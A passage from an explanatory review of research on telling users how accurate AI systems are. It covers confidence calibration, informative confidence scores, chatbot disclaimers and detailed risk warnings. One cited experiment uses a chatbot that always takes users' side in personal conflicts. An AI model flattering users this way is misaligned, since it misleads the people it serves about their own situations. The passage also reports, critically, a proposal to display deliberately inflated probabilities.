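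The cases people saw mattered much more for calibration than the introduction did. The five sets of cases accounted for about 31% of the variation in calibration for trust and 33% for accuracy estimates, while the introductions accounted for about 3%. This comparison probably exaggerates the influence of experience. Even if everyone had rated every case 70, the gap between rating and accuracy would have varied by set, because accuracy did. Part of the 31% therefore comes from differences between the sets rather than from what people learned. In the ratings themselves, the sets accounted for 6% to 7% of the variation and the introductions for about 5%.

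Ventura and colleagues also expected calibration to improve over the 15 cases, but found no evidence that it did. They couldn't fit a reliable statistical model of how calibration changed from case to case, so they may have missed a small improvement. Participants also never learned the correct diagnoses, which is a more basic obstacle to improvement.

People can learn to interpret an AI's confidence scores if they find out after each judgement whether they were right. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people saw an AI's confidence score and judged whether it had correctly identified the most common colour of dot on a screen. They made 50 judgements and got feedback after each one. With an overconfident AI, participants learned to discount its inflated scores, and their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten judgements to 87% in the last ten. When higher confidence meant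 the AI was more likely to be wrong, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern. The scores were far more informative than most real ones, since someone who knew the pattern could have been right 97% of the time.

### Does it help to make confidence scores accurate?

Confidence scores could help people decide which outputs to doubt, but many models are overconfident. For example, it might rain on only 70% of the days for which a model gives a 90% chance of rain. Developers can correct this by calibrating the scores to match how often the events happen.

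In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested whether calibration changes what people do. In one experiment, 150 US online workers saw 20 rain forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people played loan officers and could revise their decisions after seeing the model's estimate of how likely each borrower was to repay. Participants learned the true outcome each time.

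Calibration cut the average gap between the model's scores and what happened from about 9 percentage points to less than 1 for rain, and from about 6 to less than 1 for loans. But people trusted the calibrated model no more than the original, and their decisions did not follow its scores more closely.

When the researchers also adjusted the calibrated scores for how people perceive probabilities, participants' decisions followed the predictions more closely in both experiments, but participants' stated trust did not change. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk, people tend to treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. If people react to "90%" as though it meant 80%, a designer can show "90%" when the true chance is 80%.

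Nizri and colleagues measured the correlation between people's ratings and the model's scores, not how often people's decisions turned out well, so their result doesn't show that decisions improved. The correction also makes the displayed number false. Someone who takes "90%" at face value will be misled, which would be hard to defend in an app that gives health advice.

It is less surprising that calibration alone showed no effect. The original scores were only moderately wrong, and with 30 to 35 people in each group, the experiments could easily have missed a small effect. Calibration also mainly changes what the scores mean and does little to help separate right outputs from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time and gives every output a score of 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores only repeat the overall accuracy figure.

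### Information about each case

Confidence scores help more when they differ clearly between right and wrong outputs. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked 110 people to pick the most common of four colours in a moving display, then let them revise their choice after seeing an AI's answer and confidence. People working alone were right about 55% of the time. The researchers varied how well the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones (0.5 means not at all, 1 means perfectly).

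| AI's accuracy | How well its confidence separated right from wrong | People's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 78% |

When the AI's confidence scores were uninformative, people using it did about as well as the AI alone. When the scores were very informative, they did much better than either they or the AI could alone, even when the AI was right only 55% of the time. Someone choosing between these systems by overall accuracy would have rejected the system with 55% accuracy, although it led to better decisions than three of the four more accurate systems.

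These are favourable conditions. Participants learned the correct answer after each of 100 trials, so they had time to discover what the scores meant, and the scores separated right from wrong outputs almost perfectly, which is rare in real systems. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a simple rule scored 69.5% on visual puzzles, while people who saw the same AI probabilities scored 60.5%. The rule accepted the AI's answer only when its most likely option had a much higher probability than the next, and otherwise kept the person's answer. The researchers devised the rule after the experiment, so its score may be inflated, but the result suggests that the probabilities contained information that people didn't use.

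Reasons that people can check may be easier to use than a number. In another experiment from the same paper, 80 people answered LSAT questions with an AI that was right 60% of the time. They scored 48.5% when they saw only its answers and 47.0% when they also saw its probabilities. With explanations written by a language model, they scored 72.5%, more than the AI alone, but still corrected fewer than half of its mistakes. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI, similarly found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

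Checking a reason takes some knowledge of the subject, which the skin app's users may not have. In Li and Steyvers's mathematical model, confidence scores make no difference to someone who can only guess, because that person should always follow the AI. Overall accuracy is then the only number that matters. But if the user can ask somebody else, a low confidence score can be a good reason to show the mark on their arm to a doctor, even though it can't help them judge the mark themselves.

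## What can users of chatbots be told about accuracy?

Companies can tell chatbot users which kinds of answers are likely to be wrong and how to check an answer. No single accuracy figure holds for everything a chatbot does, so most products show a general warning that AI can make mistakes. Most people already know this, and the warning has little clear effect on how they use the answers. More detailed information about risks lowers trust, but it has not made people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot.

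### Why a chatbot has no single accuracy

The skin app does only one job, but people use the same chatbot to plan a trip, check a contract, solve a physics problem or talk about feeling lonely. The chatbot's error rate differs between these tasks, and it can't be measured for a conversation about loneliness, which has no right answer.

Developers publish benchmark scores, which give the share of questions a model gets right on a fixed test. A score of 90% on a law exam is weak evidence of how well the model answers questions about drug doses. The score may not even apply to a user's own legal question, which could leave out facts that an exam question would include.

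*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes a medical trial that shows both problems. The trial gave 1,298 lay people descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what to do next. Some had help from one of three chatbot models. The researchers also tested the models alone.

| | Models alone | People using the models |
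|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Less than 34.5% |
| Chose an appropriate next step | 56.3% | Less than 44.2% |

The average of the models' two scores is 75.6%, which isn't their accuracy on either task. Neither score predicted how well people would do with a model's help. People who used a model did no better than a control group using whatever resources they normally would. The models, such as GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones would probably score higher on their own, but a high score doesn't guarantee that users benefit.

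It is also unclear what to count. A skin app's output is either right or wrong, but a chatbot's answer may contain ten claims. If each has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, all ten will be right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). The chatbot could then be called "95% accurate" or "60% accurate", depending on whether one counts claims or answers.

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can reliably estimate how often a prompt leads to harm, because people can ask anything and answers to the same question vary. Products such as ChatGPT and Gemini instead display a short disclaimer, which can't help users decide which tasks to trust the chatbot with because it applies equally to every task.

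### Most people already know

For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 people in the US in May 2025. Seventy percent thought generative AI, which includes chatbots and programs that make images or video, made mistakes at least sometimes, while 20% thought it rarely or never did. Users and non-users were about equally aware of mistakes.

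The survey also asked people to describe in their own words whether they checked the AI's output. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 669 (75%) said they checked at least sometimes. About a quarter mentioned comparing it with other sources, often through a web search. People who didn't check said the task was unimportant, they trusted the AI, or checking would defeat the purpose of saving time.

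These answers are self-reported, and some people may have said they checked because it sounds responsible. Answers also depend on how researchers ask. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly, also in May 2025. When shown a list of several ways to check, about 95% of respondents said they checked some of the time. But the same people only moderately agreed that they often double-checked answers, averaging 3.4 out of 5.

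Some people check only when something looks wrong. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 99 people (11%) said they checked if a result seemed suspicious or contradicted what they knew. People who do this will miss plausible errors.

A general warning that chatbots make errors may still tell some users something new. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of plausible but false chatbot output, 31% of participants reported a significant loss of trust because of such errors. Some of them seem to have learned about the problem only from an example in the survey. Another 49% said their trust had not changed.

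The survey by Warren and colleagues also offers some support for the IBM designers' view that performance information matters less when less is at stake. Respondents rated how important it would be to know when a chatbot was not confident in its answer. For health advice, 79% considered this important, compared with 42% for role-playing and games. Even for everyday questions such as recipes, a majority (59%) considered it important.

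### Warnings people like

Kelley and colleagues then tested possible wording. Respondents read draft messages and could highlight any words they liked or found helpful with one virtual highlighter, and any they disliked or found unhelpful with another. Some drafts were paragraphs that might appear in a company's blog post, and others were short notices that might appear beside an answer. For each phrase, the researchers compared how many people liked it with how many disliked it.

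People preferred instructions such as "double-check for accuracy" and "verify results" to statements such as "AI can make mistakes". They also liked reading that they could give feedback and that the technology was constantly improving. They particularly disliked text about AI giving inconsistent results.

These results show which messages people like, but not whether the messages work. Someone who dislikes a warning may still be more careful after reading it, and the popular claim that AI is "constantly improving" doesn't help anyone judge an answer. Three of the five researchers work at Google, which sells generative AI and has an interest in messages that customers like.

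Respondents could also say what else they wanted to know. Many wanted nothing more, but others asked how to check results, where the AI gets its information, how it affects society and how accurate it is. One wrote, "I would want to know how frequently AI is wrong." Another asked which categories were more reliable. Respondents had just read several messages about mistakes, which may have prompted these questions. Kelley and colleagues don't report how many people asked them. Still, some lay users want a performance figure, and some want one for each kind of task.

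### Do general warnings change what people do?

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the wording of ChatGPT's own warning on 186 medical students. The students diagnosed three ambiguous cases, then read an argument, supposedly from ChatGPT, for the other diagnosis. They switched to that diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it.

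The students followed so little of the advice that a warning could hardly have made them follow less. The estimate was also imprecise, since the data are compatible with the warning halving the odds of switching or more than doubling them. Lay users, who have less knowledge with which to judge the advice, might respond differently.

A reminder to check had more effect in an earlier experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. They asked 400 online workers to answer two LSAT logic questions and estimate the contents of jars in two photographs. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o. The researchers had selected the advice so that good and bad answers were about equally common. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it.

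The reminder improved appropriate reliance on the logic questions but not on the jars. The researchers measured appropriate reliance by dividing how often people followed right advice by how often they followed wrong advice. The difference may be because people can check a logical argument by rereading the question, but can't count hidden chickpeas in a photograph. If so, advice to check will help least when users have no way of checking. Even on the logic questions, the group with the reminder did not give significantly more correct answers.

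Warnings can also change people's opinions of a chatbot without changing its influence on them. For *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner stating that the chatbot was AI made no detectable difference. A banner warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong reduced trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations depending on the kind of trust. But people who saw this warning felt about as sure that they were in the right as those who didn't, and were no more willing to repair the relationship. These results may not apply to warnings about factual errors, because people may find it easier to discount a wrong date than a compliment.

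Blanchard and colleagues reviewed research relevant to chatbots that organisations provide to customers, patients or employees. They conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures to introduce but have the weakest and most mixed effects. Telling people where a system tends to fail looks more promising. In a 2023 experiment they cite, descriptions of a system's typical failures helped people detect errors in three tasks.

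The review distinguishes between being sceptical of an answer, checking it and acting on it. All 18 studies in its main table examined whether people relied on the AI, but only two examined scepticism and only six checking. So if a warning fails, researchers often can't tell whether people ignored it, didn't bother to check, or checked and missed the error. Few of the studies involved a real organisation's chatbot. A company's name might make people less sceptical, particularly if its advertising presents the chatbot as reliable.

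Organisations also can't count on a disclaimer to protect them legally. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

### Explaining the risks in detail

Zhou and colleagues tested whether more detailed information works better than the standard disclaimer, "AI can make mistakes". They randomly assigned 500 US adults to five groups. One group saw only this disclaimer, in a simulated chatbot. The other four first read a series of cards, each describing a risk with an example of a bad answer and why it was bad. The cards covered either general risks of chatbots or risks specific to health, with or without an explanation of how the technology causes them.

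Everyone then saw the same five scripted health conversations and rated their trust in chatbots for health information. Trust averaged 2.73 out of 5 among people who had read any of the cards and 3.13 among those who had not. The reported effect size is d = −0.45, where d is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. If the ratings in both groups follow a bell curve, there is about a 62% chance that a random person who read the cards would trust chatbots less than a random person who didn't.

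Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks (d = −0.26), even though both used health examples. Explaining how the technology causes the risks made no clear further difference.

The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot for health information, although the researchers had expected them to. Average confidence was 3.85 out of 5 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Many people commented that people should verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how.

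The effects depended on how much people knew about AI, which the researchers measured with two quiz questions. Among people who saw only the disclaimer, those who knew least trusted chatbots most and were most confident about when to rely on them. The cards reduced trust most among people with low scores and increased confidence only among those with high scores. They made people who dislike effortful thinking less confident. These analyses were exploratory, and two questions are a crude test of knowledge.

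The effect of the cards also depended on the task. The researchers asked how comfortable people would be using a chatbot and using a search engine for each of five purposes. The cards shifted preferences away from the chatbot for medical questions (d = −0.29) and for help in living with a condition such as arthritis (d = −0.30). They made little difference to preferences for emotional companionship, where people preferred the chatbot with or without the cards. Information about factual errors may matter little to someone who mainly wants company.

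Lower trust is an improvement only if people trusted chatbots too much before. That may well be true of the people who knew least, but the experiment didn't test whether anyone made better decisions. Information about limits can also raise trust, as it did in the skin-cancer experiment by Ventura and colleagues. The results may differ because a short note about one weakness seems honest, while a series of bad answers is alarming.

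### A percentage beside each answer

A company could also show how confident the chatbot is in each answer. Warren and colleagues tested this with 5,151 US adults. Each saw a screenshot of one right or wrong chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers had nothing added. The others came with a "high" or "low" confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), links to sources, or sources combined with confident or cautious wording.

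People rated an answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average when they saw a high-confidence signal and 3.62 when they saw a low-confidence one. Their ratings of right and wrong answers differed by almost the same amount, at 3.77 and 3.62. The researchers had assigned the confidence levels without regard to whether the answer was right, so a meaningless signal affected ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did.

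The type of display made little difference. People trusted answers with a percentage slightly less than those with a "high" or "low" label, although most of the eight people the researchers had interviewed earlier preferred percentages. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer had a detectable effect on trust. Among those who had seen a confidence signal, trust fell by 1.42 points if the answer was wrong and rose by 0.45 if it was right. As in the speed-dating experiments, people responded much more to the result they saw than to what they had read beforehand.

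A percentage may be hard to use because people interpret it differently. In the interviews, some people took it as the chance that the answer was right, some as the share of the answer that was right, and some as how closely the answer followed its source. One person thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so users didn't need to check it again. Several people changed their interpretation during the interview.

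A count could make the meaning clearer. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) proposes showing how many claims in a text have support, for example "5/5 Claims Verified". But readers could take this to mean that they have nothing left to check.

### Does one ability make people trust others?

An accuracy figure for one task could mislead people if they apply it to another. Someone who sees that a chatbot is excellent at physics may assume it is also good at medicine. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea with 270 US users of the discussion website Reddit. An AI assistant appeared beside a post about COVID-19 vaccines. For some participants it only summarised the post, while for others it also added topic tags and a fact-check.

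People who saw three functions thought the assistant could do more, but they did not reliably think it more intelligent or trust it more. Just showing more functions may therefore do little for trust. However, the researchers measured trust in the assistant as a whole, not in functions participants hadn't seen, and gave no information about how well the assistant performed any function. The experiment therefore can't show whether a high score on one task would raise trust in the assistant on other tasks.

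### What nobody seems to have tested

A search found no experiments that showed lay users a chatbot's benchmark score, its hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) or its success rate on a particular task, though some may exist. Research on chatbots has mostly looked at other kinds of information. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites studies of accuracy information for earlier decision aids, but the studies it cites for chatbots mostly concern explanations and expressions of uncertainty. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a large experiment on explanations and sources, the assistant was right half the time, but the researchers did not tell participants this.

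The diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues comes close, but people saw the tool's error percentage only after watching it make the errors. The effect of the percentage therefore can't be separated from the effect of watching the errors.

Researchers could test this directly by giving some people a figure for the task they are about to do, others a figure for a different task, and others only the usual warning, then recording which answers they checked and which they followed. Researchers would also have to choose which figure to give. For someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot about their symptoms, the medical trial's success rate for people using the models would be more useful than the much higher score of the models alone.
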